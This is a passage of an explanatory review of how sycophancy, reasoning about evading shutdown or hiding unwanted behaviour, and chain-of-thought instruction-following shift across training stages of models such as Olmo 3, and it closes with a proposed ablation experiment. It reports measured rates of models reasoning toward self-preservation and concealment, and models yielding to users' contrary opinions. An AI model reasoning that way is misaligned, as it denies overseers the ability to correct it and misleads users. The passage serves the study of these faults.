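In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) examined 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models. Olmo 3 7B became much more likely to yield to a user's contrary opinion before post-training began, when its developers introduced instruction data late in pre-training. They also found that models with the same base but different post-training gave in on different questions. A stage could therefore repair some cases and introduce new failures without changing the average.

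### Can a fault come and go within one stage?

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested 16 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think on 76 tasks. The tasks look for reasoning about such things as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. These are the shares of responses with such reasoning:

| Checkpoint | Share |
|---|---|
| After SFT | 25.0% |
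| After DPO | 38.2% |
| RL step 200 | 46.1% |
| RL step 800 | 22.4% |
| Finished model | 11.8% |

RL appeared to have made the model worse at step 200 but better by the end of the run, so a developer's conclusion would have depended on when they stopped. The exact figures are uncertain because two judge models agreed on only 55% of the responses from step 200. Alparslan and colleagues also capped responses at 1,024 tokens, which may have cut the model off before it reached an answer. If its chains of thought grew longer during RL, the cap could explain part of the later decline.

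Other faults hardly change at any stage. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), Olmo 3's score for telling sound descriptions of a source's methods from incoherent ones rose from 0.44 to 0.61 during post-training. Its corresponding score for fabricated statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06.

### What the reports leave unmeasured

The developers' stage-by-stage results contain no human ratings of real conversations. The Chatbot Arena votes on R1 cover only the finished model.

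The developers don't test how easily a reader could find a mistake in the finished model's chain of thought. Benchmarks such as IFEval score only the answer. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether models follow instructions about the chain of thought itself, such as its language, format and length. Of the many open models tested, including gpt-oss, Qwen3 and R1, even the best followed these instructions in fewer than 25% of cases.

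Warmth is harder to test because it overlaps with sycophancy. Z.ai trains GLM-5 to be empathetic, but Yang and colleagues count emotional validation of the user as a fault in one of their tests. Olmo 3's average score on that test rose from 52.9% in the base model to 83.9% after SFT. A developer could see part of that rise as either an improvement in manners or a new problem.

Most of the benchmarks also stop after one answer. A model may follow a request for short replies in its first response but no longer follow it by the eighth. Blank and colleagues added only one turn and found a large change that a single-turn test would have missed.

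### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test would start from a single checkpoint that has finished reasoning RL. If the developer plans to add SFT on general data, RL for instruction following and RLHF, leaving out each stage in turn would show what it adds to the other two.

That could still mislead if two stages repair the same fault, because removing only one would make no difference and both would look useless. The developer should therefore also train versions with only one of the stages and a version with none, bringing the total to eight, including the full sequence. A version that skips a stage could get an equal amount of extra reasoning RL instead, so that all versions train for the same length of time. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

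People would then hold conversations of about ten turns with two versions at a time, without knowing which was which, and choose the better one. Detecting a preference of 55% to 45% with reasonable confidence takes about 800 independent comparisons. Other readers could test readability directly by looking for known errors in the chains of thought. Because raters may prefer a model that agrees with them, the experiment would also need factual questions on which the user objects to a correct answer. Any judge model should use instructions that were not used to train the reward model.

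This would be expensive for a model the size of R1 but realistic for one with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of the DPO stage for one of their comparisons. RL costs more, but NVIDIA's open 8B Nemotron-Cascade recipe is a starting point. The results might not hold for much larger models, since RL affected factual recall so differently in R1-Zero and in the smaller models Yao and colleagues tested.
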